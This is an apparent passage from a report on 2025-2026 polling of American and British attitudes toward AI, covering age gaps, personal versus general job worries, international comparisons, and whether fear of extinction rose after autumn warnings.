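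Some polls show young people as less gloomy about AI than older people. CBS News (2026) found in May that they were somewhat less likely than older Americans to expect job losses. In YouGov's spring survey, which let people pick several feelings about AI, 22% of adults under 30 chose "excited", compared with 5% of those over 65, and they were also less likely to choose "concerned". Another YouGov poll, YouGov (2026), found in May that 45% of adults under 30 thought AI would likely bring economic gains for everyone, compared with fewer than a third of people over 45. Young people seem divided rather than uniformly hostile. Their views of jobs and of businesses have changed most. Gallup found that 41% of young people had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 29% the year before.

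None of these age trends is about extinction, so they can't show whether young people have become more afraid that AI will kill them or are only more worried about graduating into a bad job market.

### One's own job and everyone else's

People have consistently worried more about jobs in general than about their own. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% of workers were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace, but 32% thought it would mean fewer opportunities for themselves. YouGov found a similar gap in spring 2026.

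People can consistently say that AI will eliminate jobs and that their own job is safe. If everyone correctly expected AI to eliminate one job in ten, 100% would say that jobs would disappear, and nine in ten could be right to think their own job was safe. Some respondents, though, may just think that misfortune happens to others.

The same pattern appears well beyond work. In the spring survey, 31% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and 31% expected a positive effect on their own lives. But 46% expected a negative effect on society, compared with 28% who expected one on their own lives. Travis M. found that only 2.4% of participants were more worried about themselves than about society.

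People have probably become more worried about their own jobs. In late 2024, 72% of respondents told YouGov that they were not concerned about losing their job or hours because of AI. By spring 2026, 55% of workers were not very or not at all concerned. The two groups may not match exactly, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 17 points. In May, YouGov asked more broadly about the jobs that people and their families depended on, and a larger share, 51%, were very or somewhat worried, perhaps because a household often has more than one job to lose.

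This difference between self and others may partly explain why poll results for the two fears are so different. A worker can think that AI will take jobs and still feel safe, because she can point to things she does that a machine can't. She can't expect to be spared from extinction in the same way, so she will worry about it unless she thinks it is unlikely or remote, or doesn't think about it.

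### Britain and other countries

British polls changed more visibly with the warnings than American ones did. YouGov (2023) reported a sudden 10-point rise, after six years of asking, in the share of Britons who named AI as one of the top threats to human survival. This is consistent with the flat American results for 2023, because the British series began long before ChatGPT and could show a rise that had ended by the time YouGov first asked Americans in April. The British question also makes people choose between dangers, so it is closer to a measure of salience than a question about concern is.

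Worry about AI was rising again in Britain in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But by late October, privacy and trust stood out as concerns, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, and half of Britons were using AI every week.

People in other countries are generally less worried about AI than Americans are. *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows* (Jungco, 2025) describes a survey of 25 countries. About half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. Italians were as worried as Americans.

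That survey was about AI in daily life and provides little evidence about either fear. The finding that job loss worries people more than extinction is therefore well supported for the United States but much less so elsewhere.

### Whether the autumn rise lasted

No pollster published results for the same question about extinction in August, September and November, which would have been the best test. The nearest substitute is a Quinnipiac question about daily life. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 53% at the end of September, after three weeks of warnings about the end of humanity. People therefore did not become more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives after the warnings, but their fear of extinction may still have risen.

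General worry was still high in October. Ortutay and Sanders reported on 8 October that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC News and *Washington Post* poll, which Ipsos carried out from 9 to 13 October, 57% called AI bad for society. In the same poll, 17% thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2% thought it was extremely good. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports that majorities saw risks in AI and fewer people saw benefits.

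But a YouGov poll had already found in May that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and Quinnipiac's 55% dates from March. The October results therefore show that worry remained widespread a month after Coxon's posts, but not that it rose in September. The clearest sign of a lasting change is the rise among liberals, but YouGov measured that against 2023, so some or all of it may have happened before the warnings.
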